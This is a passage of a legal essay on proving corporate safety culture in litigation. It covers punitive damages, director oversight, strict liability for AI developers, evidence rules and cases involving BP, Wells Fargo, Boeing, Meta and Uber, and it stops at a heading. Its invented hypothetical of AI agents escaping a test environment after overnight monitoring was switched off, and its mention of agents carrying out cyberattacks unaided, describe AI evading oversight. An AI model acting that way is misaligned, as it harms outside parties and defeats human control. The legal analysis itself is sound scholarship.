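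He was plainly uncomfortable with this. BP had entrusted a critical decision in a huge operation to these two men. Somebody at BP had to interpret the test, he wrote, and "who that person is should have little legal significance", since the pressurised oil and gas would have behaved the same way if an executive had misread the result.

Alabama asked Judge Barbier whether BP would have been liable for punitive damages under the precedents of other federal circuits. The Ninth Circuit required only that the reckless employee be in a managerial position, and Barbier found that both BP employees were. The First Circuit also required some culpability on the company's part, and he thought BP would have been liable there too. The US Supreme Court had considered the question in 2008, in the litigation over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but divided equally and left it unresolved. BP's liability for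 punitive damages therefore depended on which circuit's precedents applied to the same conduct.

Outside maritime law, each state has its own rule on when a company owes punitive damages for its employees' acts. Barbier cited authority that most courts allow them even if nobody senior approved the acts. California, home to several of the largest AI developers, makes them harder to win.

### California's managing agent rule

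To recover punitive damages under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a claimant must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil claim. A defendant who did not mean to injure anyone acts with malice only if their conduct was despicable and showed a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety, so recklessness alone is not enough.

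Subsection (b) deals with employers. An employer pays punitive damages for an employee's act in only three situations:

- It knew beforehand that the employee was unfit, and employed them in conscious disregard of others' safety.
- It authorised or ratified the wrong.
- It was itself guilty of oppression, fraud or malice.

If the employer is a corporation, the knowledge, approval or malice must belong to "an officer, director, or managing agent", according to the text published by FindLaw. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court settled a disagreement among lower courts about the meaning of "managing agent". It held that a managing agent has substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy, and that the power to hire and fire people does not alone make someone a managing agent.

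A pattern of company practice can help to satisfy subsection (b), but it can't replace the senior person. The most generous decision for claimants is *Romo v. Ford Motor Company* (2002), about a Ford Bronco whose roof collapsed when it rolled over, killing three members of a family. Ford argued that the family had not shown malice in any particular employee. The appeal court replied that a company cannot protect itself with layers of committees. When designing, making and selling a car involves the whole organisation, a jury may infer that somebody with authority consciously disregarded safety. There was evidence that Ford's policymakers had overridden their own safety engineers and declined to test the roof. (The US Supreme Court later sent the case back for reconsideration of the $290 million punitive award.)

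Claimants have since tried to extend *Romo*. Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal vacates $15 million punitive damages award in asbestos-injury case* (2021) describes a suit against J-M Manufacturing, which had sold asbestos pipes. The claimants' lawyers told the jury that "they" had behaved despicably, without explaining who "they" were. The appeal court read *Romo* as allowing circumstantial evidence that information had reached the people who made policy, but it vacated the punitive award because these claimants had offered no evidence of how management made decisions.

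The most direct test of a culture argument involved PG&E, the utility in the San Bruno prosecution. In September 2015 a tree touched one of its power lines and started the Butte Fire, which burned more than 70,000 acres and killed two people. More than 2,000 claimants sued, and their allegations included a corporate culture that put profit above safety. They had evidence that a risk committee had assumed the company's controls were working, that audits used unsound statistics, and that a contractor's inspector had not been trained to spot this kind of dangerous tree.

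In 2018 a California appeal court threw out wildfire victims' claim for punitive damages against PG&E under section 3294 before trial. The judges accepted that a policy can show malice if it was adopted in knowing disregard of safety. They also accepted that a court may piece together what a large company's many managing agents knew and did, which is a form of aggregation limited to senior people. But they refused to infer from the failure of a safety policy that the company had chosen to ignore the risk. PG&E was spending more than $190 million a year on managing trees near its lines, and the judges found that the evidence showed carelessness at most. They considered the San Bruno explosion too different from a wildfire to support the claim.

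Company practice also affects the amount of punitive damages. In a 2005 case about fraud by Ford, a lower court had cut a $10 million punitive award to $53,435. The California Supreme Court agreed that $10 million was too much, but told the lower court to reconsider the award because fraud is more reprehensible when it is a repeated corporate practice than when it happens once.

In the invented case, the developer would defend itself as PG&E did, by pointing to its safety framework, testing budget and usual monitoring. The outside firm would say that, to launch on time, the developer dropped a safeguard that it considered necessary, which resembles what Ford did. That comparison works only if the firm can trace the decision to someone senior enough. C's team is almost certainly too junior. The officers who approved the bonuses are senior enough, but paying staff for launches is hardly despicable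 conduct. The firm's best hope is that one of the managers who closed the warnings had real authority over testing policy and understood what the warnings meant.

Section 3294(b) does protect the careful developer. If one engineer hid all three facts, the company would pay compensation but not punitive damages, unless someone senior later approved the deception.

### Directors who never asked

Shareholders can also sue directors over how a company handles safety. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors must make a good faith effort to oversee the business. Lawyers call a claim for breach of this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored it.

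Claimants rarely got far with this argument until the case against Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. Listeria in its products made many people ill and killed three. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed. According to the law firm Troutman's summary, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no process requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and that its minutes recorded no regular discussion of it.

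Blue Bell made only ice cream. Its managers reported to the board on operations, but they decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court held that this was not enough for an issue that was "essential and mission critical" (quoted in JD Supra).

The shareholders of Boeing made a similar claim after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In September 2021 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss it. The shareholders alleged that the board had neglected aircraft safety and concentrated on rapid production, and the case settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports. (The criminal case against Boeing was separate.)

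Board papers that never mention safety are powerful evidence because Delaware shareholders can demand to inspect a company's records before they sue. A judge can infer from the omission, at an early stage, that the directors never discussed safety. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) concludes that directors should document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders.

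In both cases, the judges were deciding whether the claim could go ahead and assumed that the allegations were true, so no court found that the directors had acted in bad faith. The claims concerned the fault of individual directors. Because the shareholders sue on the company's behalf, any money goes to the company, and the families of the dead gained nothing directly from Boeing's settlement.

The invented developer's shareholders could bring such a claim against its directors if the incident had cost the company money, but the outside firm could not. An AI developer depends on its models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. The board would risk liability if it had never asked about the safety of tests, but would probably avoid it if it received a regular report full of reassuring figures, even while managers further down were closing warnings.

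### Liability without fault

Every claim discussed so far requires someone outside the developer to find out what happened inside it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes to remove that burden for the worst accidents. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because decisions about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few companies.

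One model bill would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models strictly liable, so victims would have to prove the harm and its cause, but not fault or a defect. The law already applies strict liability to blasting and storing explosives. The bill covers only catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. A developer that released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions.

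The argument about secrecy is good but overstated. Once a negligence claim survives the early stages, American claimants can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which is how so much became known about one telephone call at BP. Secrecy is the greatest obstacle at the start, when a victim must allege specific failures without having seen any internal documents. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records before suing, but gives injured strangers no such right. Strict liability would not solve every problem of proof either. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

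Choi argues that strict liability works well when the developer knows better than anyone how to prevent harm cheaply, because it must use that knowledge or pay. But if developers don't know how to make their models safe, he objects, the rule only punishes them. He accepts that people who think AI is unready for release should still prefer strict liability. This seems the right reply to his objection, since a developer that can't make a model safe can at least choose not to release it.

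Making a developer pay after it has taken every sensible precaution seems unfair, but excusing it leaves the loss with the victim, who had even less control over the model.

The comparison with explosives is more doubtful, because experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, whereas everyone recognises that dynamite is dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, but thought frontier AI might conceivably qualify if it could carry out cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, which strengthens the comparison, although the damage was far from catastrophic. A legislature could settle the question by statute.

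Judges have also tended to reintroduce fault into strict liability. American product liability began as a strict rule and now depends largely on whether the maker acted reasonably. The model bill is meant to prevent this by removing the need to prove a defect.

A middle course would keep the fault requirement but make the developer prove that it had taken care. This would address the complaint about secrecy, because the developer has the records. Safety culture would also remain relevant, since the developer would have to explain any warnings it had closed. The European Commission proposed a milder approach in 2022, with court-ordered disclosure and a presumption of causation, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

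The model bill would not help the outside firm, because its damaged computers are worth far less than $1 billion. If the agents had instead blacked out a city, both the invented developer and the careful developer whose engineer hid the facts would have to compensate the victims, whatever their culture. To also get punitive damages in California, victims would presumably still need clear and convincing evidence of malice by an officer, director or managing agent.

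## How culture is proved in court

A lawyer has to prove a company's culture from particular messages, decisions and figures. Nearly all of these come from the company's own files, which American claimants can demand before trial and prosecutors can subpoena. Companies that destroy such records, or avoid creating them, raise a separate problem. Some kinds of record are much better evidence than others.

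### Six kinds of evidence

Internal messages are the best evidence of what particular people knew on a particular date. They are much weaker evidence of attitudes across a company, because a lawyer can pick a dozen bad ones out of millions. A callous message is stronger evidence of those attitudes if its author was senior or if colleagues treated it as normal in their replies.

*Targets and pay* can show what a company wanted and why an employee might have broken a rule to deliver it. But almost every firm pays people for sales or launches. A target starts to look like evidence of fault when staff could not meet it honestly or safely and the people who set it knew that.

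Records of how a company handled warnings are usually the most valuable evidence, since a single file may show what the danger was, who heard about it and what they did next. They can also lead jurors to judge the company with hindsight. A company that receives thousands of reports a year will have closed a few that later turned out to matter, so a fair jury would want to know how many similar reports were false alarms.

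*Staffing and budgets* are decisions that senior people make, so they are useful evidence under rules like California's that require fault near the top. But a baseline for judging them is hard to find. Pacific Gas and Electric defeated a claim for punitive damages partly by pointing to how much it spent on tree maintenance. A cut made after a warning is stronger evidence than a budget that merely looks small.

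Any company can write a rule against misconduct, but whether it disciplined or promoted the people who broke that rule can show what it tolerated.

*Departures from the company's own policy* show that the company knew of a precaution and thought it worth having. The invented developer could hardly argue that overnight monitoring was pointless if its safety framework promised it. American courts generally treat a broken internal rule as some evidence of carelessness, but not as the legal standard, because companies could then reduce their liability by having no rules. A single departure may only be a lapse, but routine departures amount to the company's real policy.

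### Wells Fargo

Prosecutors used most of these kinds of evidence against the American bank Wells Fargo. Between 2002 and 2016, employees in its retail division, the Community Bank, opened millions of accounts and products that were fraudulent or that customers had not authorised. They forged signatures and moved customers' money into new accounts so that the accounts would count as sales. Some changed customers' contact details so that satisfaction surveys would not reach them. The bank admitted all this in February 2020 in a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the US Department of Justice, a type of agreement under which the government holds off prosecuting a company that keeps to certain terms.

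Wells Fargo had told investors that it sold customers only what they needed, but the head of the division, whom prosecutors called Executive A, based sales plans on volume. By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. Managers responded by putting extreme pressure on employees, many of whom believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals.

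The bank also published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of products per household. Growth in this metric affected Executive A's pay. In October 2012 the division's risk officer asked in an email why Executive A would propose a plan "that we know isn't attainable". The colleague in charge of accounts and debit cards replied that Executive A was "backed up against the wall" because of the metric. The two emails gave prosecutors evidence of the target, a motive for it and the knowledge that staff could not reach it.

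Complaints had been arriving for a decade by then. In 2002 the bank fired a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, for faking sales. An internal investigator wrote of a "growing plague" in 2004, and another described the problem in 2005 as "spiraling out of control". By 2012 regional executives were regularly telling Executive A that the goals were too high and encouraged misconduct. One senior colleague suggested ending bonuses for unfunded accounts and unused debit cards. Executive A would not fundamentally change the model, and the division raised its sales plans nearly every year until 2013. Without these complaints, the targets would be evidence of little more than ambition.

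The disciplinary record is more ambiguous. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300. In another case, this enforcement of company rules would be good evidence for the defence. But almost everyone who was dismissed or resigned worked in the branches. Executive A held up managers who tolerated violations as models of success, and the division's leaders led the board to think that the cause was individual misconduct.

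Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to settle a criminal investigation and two civil matters, including $500 million for investors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. The bank accepted responsibility for the acts of its officers and employees, thousands of whom had broken the law. The legal basis was ordinary respondeat superior, not culture. The targets and complaints explained why so many had broken the law, and they made the offence more serious. Prosecutors listed the role of senior leaders in "causing and/or allowing" the conduct among their reasons for the terms.

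The bank's admissions are also less reliable than findings after a trial. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and a company that wants to avoid prosecution has good reason to accept the prosecutors' account. Still, a well-represented bank is unlikely to have admitted that its goals caused the fraud if the documents had contradicted this.

### Boeing

The criminal case against Boeing began with a much narrower account of who was to blame. Two of the company's technical pilots deceived staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, about MCAS, a part of the 737 MAX's flight control system that was involved in both of the crashes that led to the shareholders' claim. Those staff were responsible for deciding how much extra training pilots needed before flying the new model, and Boeing saved an estimated $243.6 million by avoiding training in full-flight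 simulators.

In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the prosecution for three years. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the US Department of Justice said Boeing did not need an independent monitor because the misconduct was not "pervasive across the organization", few employees had taken part, and senior management had not facilitated it. Other people at Boeing had told different FAA officials about the expanded role of MCAS. A BloombergQuint columnist, in *Were Boeing's Max Woes Really Not Pervasive?*, found it striking how far the department had blamed two rogue employees.

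After the crashes Congress also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews, mostly with Boeing employees at six sites. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture. Interviewees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit of employees who approve designs and inspections on the FAA's behalf, but managers could still retaliate against them when ranking staff for pay and furloughs. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of executives' 2022 annual incentive award.

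The review panel found no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions of it. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the regulator agreed with all 53 recommendations.

The panel's report and the prosecutors' 2021 account address different questions, so the report does not prove the prosecutors wrong. The prosecutors described how many people took part in one deception. The panel mostly described how employees experienced safety management in 2023, after several years of reform, and did not investigate any accident. Both accounts could be true, since two people can lie to a regulator whether their company's culture is good or bad. Each also has weaknesses as evidence. The prosecutors were justifying a lenient term in a negotiated deal, and some of the panel's interviewees mentioned that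 Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

The 2021 agreement then made culture a legal duty for Boeing, which had promised to "create and foster a culture of ethics and compliance with the law". In May 2024 prosecutors declared that it had broken the agreement. The US Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) gives their reasons, mainly warnings and departures from policy. Boeing's risk assessments had identified the danger of doing assembly steps out of order, but senior executives put more weight on keeping aircraft moving through the factories. The company had also received hundreds of internal reports of employees breaking its rules for "stamping" work as complete. Staff at its plant in Charleston, South Carolina, had stamped unfinished steps.

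This is good evidence of a weak culture, but no court tested it. The agreement let prosecutors decide at their sole discretion whether Boeing had broken it, and the parties recorded that the prosecutors' views on this were theirs alone. The failings also concerned how aircraft were built, not the deception over MCAS.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December. In May 2025 the government offered a non-prosecution agreement instead and asked him to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families and safety measures. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant.

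O'Connor granted the request to dismiss the case on 6 November 2025 but criticised it severely (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The government had previously insisted that only an independent monitor could remedy Boeing's "corporate criminal culture". He thought the new deal failed to secure the accountability that the flying public needed. However, a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with the prosecutors about the public interest. The Fifth Circuit denied the families' petitions in 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

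O'Connor also recalled that a jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots, whose main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the failure of Boeing's corporate culture. O'Connor thought the government's case against the company, which never went to trial, had the same theme. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that the misconduct was not pervasive. An employee can evidently use a company's culture as a defence, so evidence of culture may make individuals harder to convict.

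### Meta and YouTube

In 2026 juries considered how two technology companies had designed their products. The claimant in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman whom the court called KGM, or Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Meta's Instagram at eleven, and said her addiction to them had worsened her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, but they settled before trial.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. This made the companies' internal reasoning more important. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives discussed efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep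 them on its platforms. The lawyers argued that both companies knew they were harming young people. The companies replied that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems.

On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and, having found "malice, oppression, or fraud" (quoted in Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*), another $3 million in punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts the punitive damages at $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for YouTube. Including compensation, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

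The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury sided with state prosecutors, who accused Meta of harming children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that too.

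The executives' documents mattered because of who they came from as well as what they contained. California's managing agent rule often defeats claimants who can't connect a bad decision to anyone senior enough, but Kaley's lawyers had documents from the chief executive.

Wanting to keep young users is an ordinary commercial aim, though, like wanting to launch a product on time. It becomes blameworthy when the people pursuing it know about the harm and carry on. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell which documents persuaded this one, or whether the jurors thought about culture at all. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, expect the verdict to influence thousands of similar lawsuits, where other juries will see much of the same evidence.

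### The rule against character evidence

American judges decide what evidence a jury may see, and several rules limit how a party can prove a company's culture. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal courts, and most states have similar rules.

Under Rule 404, a lawyer may not use evidence of a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor can't use evidence that a man is violent to prove that he started a fight, or bring up his earlier fights only to show that he is violent. The rule exists because jurors might give such evidence too much weight, or punish him for the earlier fights. It refers to a "person", but courts have generally applied it to companies too.

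The invented developer's lawyer would use Rule 404 against most of the outside firm's case, arguing that "culture" here is only a polite word for bad character. The lawyer would point out that the closed warnings, rushed launches and rude messages come from other days and other teams. They would argue that this evidence serves only to suggest that a company which usually cuts corners must have cut them on the night the agents escaped, an inference Rule 404 forbids.

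The firm has a good answer, because it doesn't need that inference. Nobody disputes that C's team switched off the monitors, so the firm needs evidence of culture only to show why the team did so, who knew of the danger, and whether it was an accident. Rule 404 expressly allows evidence of other acts for purposes such as proving motive, knowledge or absence of mistake. The bonuses are evidence of motive, and the closed warnings are evidence of knowledge if they concerned the model or its environment.

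The answer fails for some of the evidence. A closed warning about inaccurate test scores does not show who knew that the model might escape. It shows only that the developer was careless about something else, and a judge should exclude it. The objection would also be much stronger if the parties disputed the facts. If the monitoring logs were missing, for example, and the firm wanted the jury to conclude from the developer's general sloppiness that nobody had been watching, the firm would be using character to prove conduct.

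Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude otherwise admissible evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. Judges apply this test case by case, so lawyers can't be sure in advance how much of a company's history a jury will hear.

The objection that evidence of culture is character evidence would largely disappear if a legislature made culture an element of the offence or claim, as Australia did in its Criminal Code. When character is an essential element, Rule 405 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets lawyers prove it with specific examples of conduct. American law has no general offence or claim with culture as an element, so lawyers there must show that each piece of evidence is relevant to some other issue.

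### Habit and routine practice

Rule 406 gives the firm another way round the character rule. A lawyer may use a person's habit, or an organisation's routine practice, to prove that the person or organisation acted the same way on a particular occasion. If a company's post room always sends letters out on the day it receives them, a jury may infer that it did so with the letter in dispute.

Courts look for habits that are specific and nearly automatic. In 1979 the Fifth Circuit held that four convictions for public drunkenness in three and a half years did not make a habit. A claim that a developer neglects safety is therefore far too general. A claim that its testing teams switch off overnight monitoring in the week before a launch might qualify if records showed that they nearly always did.

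A practice regular enough to satisfy Rule 406 would also be good evidence that switching off the monitors was part of a system, as Bant's theory of systems intentionality requires, and not just a lapse by C's team.

### Repairs after the harm

After the escape, the developer would probably restore overnight monitoring, stop paying launch bonuses and set up a safety committee. A jury might take these changes as an admission that the old arrangements were bad. Rule 407 bars the use of such measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a product defect. Without the rule, a company might delay an urgent repair until the lawsuit was over.

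The rule allows the firm to use the repairs for other purposes, such as showing that continuous monitoring was feasible if the developer disputes it. The rule covers only measures taken after the harm in question, so it doesn't exclude changes the developer made after an earlier escape. Most federal courts that have considered the point also admit a company's internal investigation of an accident, because an investigation is not a repair. California's state courts don't apply their version of the rule to claims of strict product liability.

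This exclusion removes useful evidence from a case about culture. Boeing's reforms after the two crashes included a board committee on aerospace safety and a new reporting line for its engineers. These changes are good evidence of how the company had been run before, but in a federal lawsuit over the crashes, the families' lawyers could not have used them to show that Boeing was at fault.

### Hearsay

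Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and used to prove that its content is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Federal courts make a large exception, in Rule 801, for statements by a party's own employees. An employee's statement can be used against the employer if it was about a matter within the employee's job and was made while they still worked there.

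Suppose Engineer A wrote in the developer's chat, "The test environment can reach the internet." In federal court, the firm suing the developer can use that message to prove that the environment could reach the internet. If A then resigns and publishes an essay that makes the same point and calls the developer's culture reckless, the essay is hearsay, because A no longer worked there. The essay may be better informed and more carefully written than the message, but the firm would have to call A as a witness. A could then describe what A saw and heard, and the developer's lawyer could ask whether A has a grudge or owns shares in a rival. The judge might well not let A tell the jury that the culture was "reckless", since that is close to the question the jury has to decide.

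A lawyer can also use either document just to show that managers received a warning. The hearsay rule does not apply to that use, because it does not depend on the document being true. An essay that the developer's executives read before the escape could therefore help to prove that they were on notice.

California's state courts are stricter about employees' statements. They admit a statement against the employer under this kind of exception only if the employer had authorised the speaker to speak for it on the subject, which usually means someone senior. The firm might still get A's message admitted as a business record, or use it to show notice. The choice of court could therefore affect how much of the engineers' conversation a jury can treat as evidence that what the engineers said is true.

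Rule 803 has a separate hearsay exception for official reports. In a civil case, it lets in the factual findings of a legally authorised investigation by a public body, unless they seem untrustworthy. In a criminal case, prosecutors can't use it against the defendant, so they could not have relied on it to put the expert panel's findings before a jury as proof of Boeing's culture. Even in a civil case, Boeing could have objected that the panel's members described their opinions as solely their own.

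### From documents to a finding

No American statute sets out how to prove a culture, but a case like the outside firm's requires proof of a pattern, senior knowledge of the pattern, tolerance of it, and a causal link to this harm.

To prove a pattern, the firm needs evidence of more than one night without monitors. It would compare the weeks before launches with ordinary weeks. If monitoring lapsed before nine of the developer's last twelve launches and rarely at other times, the jury could reasonably find a practice. If it lapsed only once, the firm has an ordinary negligence claim about one decision.

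*Senior knowledge* means that someone with real authority knew about the practice, not just the incentive behind it. At Wells Fargo, regional executives told Executive A what the goals were causing. The invented developer's directors knew about the bonuses, but perhaps not about the monitors. The closed warnings prove only that somebody received them, so the firm would have to find out how senior those managers were and whether they read more than the subject line.

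*Tolerance* requires time and an opportunity to act. A manager who learned of the practice the day before the agents escaped can't fairly be said to have tolerated it. Wells Fargo's senior managers had known about the sales misconduct for more than a decade. A weak response can also be tolerance, as when the bank dismissed branch staff but kept raising the sales goals.

To prove the *causal link*, the firm must connect the culture to the lapse and the lapse to the damage. It would probably make the first connection by asking C under oath whether the monitors would have stayed on without the launch date. On the second, Kaley's jury had to find only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so a claimant need not rule out every other cause. But the expert panel's report could not have proved that connection for the families of the crash victims, because the panel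 had not examined why the aircraft crashed.

Doubts about the four steps add up. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent. The steps are not independent, since evidence that executives discussed a pattern also helps to prove that it existed. Jurors don't usually make this calculation, and only some of the steps are formal elements of any claim. But even with very strong evidence of a pattern, a case is weak if the evidence of causation is weak.

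Here the monitoring logs may matter more than any email. If the agents needed six hours to do the damage, a human monitor would probably have stopped them. If they needed four minutes, and the night staff usually took twenty to respond to an alarm, the missing monitors made no difference. The firm would then need to rely on another failure, such as the open internet connection, and show that the developer's culture led to it.

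## What accident investigators and regulators have found

Accident investigators have blamed safety culture for disasters much more readily than courts have. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the "probable cause" of a crash, meaning its most likely explanation. Its regulations describe investigations as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and it can recommend changes but not enforce them. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents on similar terms and calls itself a "nonregulatory" agency (CSB, 2026).

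Accident investigators and regulators want to prevent the next accident, so they look for anything a company could usefully change. If they overstate the role of culture, the company gets some unnecessary advice, but a court that made the same mistake would punish the company for something it may not have done.

Regulators can withdraw a company's permit or impose conditions on its business, as well as make recommendations. They usually need to show that the company is a risk, which is easier than showing that it is guilty.

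### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injuring about 180 other people.

In 2007 the Chemical Safety Board attributed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery to "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". Its investigators described years of cost-cutting, worn equipment and exhausted operators. They also found that the refinery's manager had commissioned a study of its safety culture from a consultancy, Telos, which reported two months before the explosion that many workers were afraid of being killed there.

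At the Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The panel surveyed the workforce at BP's five US refineries, interviewed several hundred people and reviewed company documents. It found that BP had treated its declining injury rate as a sign that its plants were safe. That rate mostly reflects slips and falls, which can be rare at a refinery even as the risk of an explosion grows. In the survey, Cherry Point, in Washington state, had the strongest safety culture, while Texas City and Toledo had the weakest.

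The Baker Panel's terms of reference excluded the cause of the explosion and blame for it. The panel conducted its survey after the disaster, when Texas City had already begun to change, so the results could not show what workers there had thought in March 2005. The Telos study is better evidence of what workers thought and what managers had been told.

The criminal case rested on much narrower grounds. A BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to one felony under the Clean Air Act for lacking adequate written procedures for keeping equipment sound and failing to properly warn contractors about the danger of fire and explosion. It paid a $50 million fine and spent three years on probation. Prosecutors could prove those failures from the refinery's own paperwork, and no offence required them to prove what BP's culture was.

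### The Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued the Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, for reporting tens of thousands of large cash deposits late. The banking regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, then appointed three people to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. They interviewed directors and staff, read internal papers and studied how the bank had handled earlier problems. They could not rule on matters already before the courts.

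Their report, published in May 2018, concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. Managers were slow to deal with risks that didn't threaten profits. Internal auditors had repeatedly rated the bank's controls against money laundering very poor, but the board's audit committee had not pressed managers hard enough to fix them. Colleagues were so keen to agree that few challenged a bad decision.

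The regulator raised the bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so the bank kept the A$1 billion but could not use it as freely. The bank also made a legally enforceable promise to carry out a reform plan. The regulator halved the extra requirement in 2020 and removed it in 2022, once it was satisfied with the bank's progress.

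The regulator relied fairly directly on the bank's culture. It may require more capital from a bank that it considers riskier, and a bank that ignores warnings plainly is riskier. It did not have to find a guilty mind or show that the culture had caused a particular breach. The separate case about the late reports ended in a civil penalty of A$700 million for breaches that the bank admitted.

### Uber at Tempe

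Companies that test automated vehicles are the closest precedent for AI developers, because they too run unfinished software that can hurt outsiders. On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and with each switch it lost its record of her earlier positions. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that a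 collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and to leave emergencies to the operator. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, in assessing risk, overseeing operators and guarding against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It called all three a consequence of the group's "inadequate safety culture". The evidence was mostly about how the group ran its tests:

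- The group had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did that job as well, without experience in safety management.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Even so, the group caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.
- About five months before the crash, the group cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so that it could run more cars.
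- The group had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because the radars might interfere with each other, and had not fully replaced what that braking could do.
- The group's policy required drug tests for operators, but it had never tested this one, even after the crash.

Operators who used a phone while operating a car were supposed to be dismissed. Of the 18 operators who broke the phone policy, Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Some of those retrained may have broken the policy in lesser ways, but a lawyer would certainly ask why they weren't dismissed. The 18 cases also show that Uber knew operators were using their phones when it was relying on a single operator in each car.

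The drug testing is the most interesting item for a lawyer, because the NTSB found that neither drugs nor fatigue affected the operator's conduct. In a negligence trial, Uber could have objected that the missed tests were irrelevant, or that they showed only that it tends to ignore its own rules, which is close to the character evidence American courts exclude.

Without evidence of that kind, though, the NTSB's explanation would be nearly circular. If the only sign of a poor culture is that supervisors didn't check on operators, blaming the culture for that adds nothing. The missed drug tests and the missing safety plan suggest a wider habit, which makes culture a real explanation. A court might therefore exclude some of the evidence that best supports a finding about culture. The exclusion would matter little, since a claimant can sue over the unwatched footage and the reduced crew without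 mentioning culture.

### Why nobody prosecuted Uber

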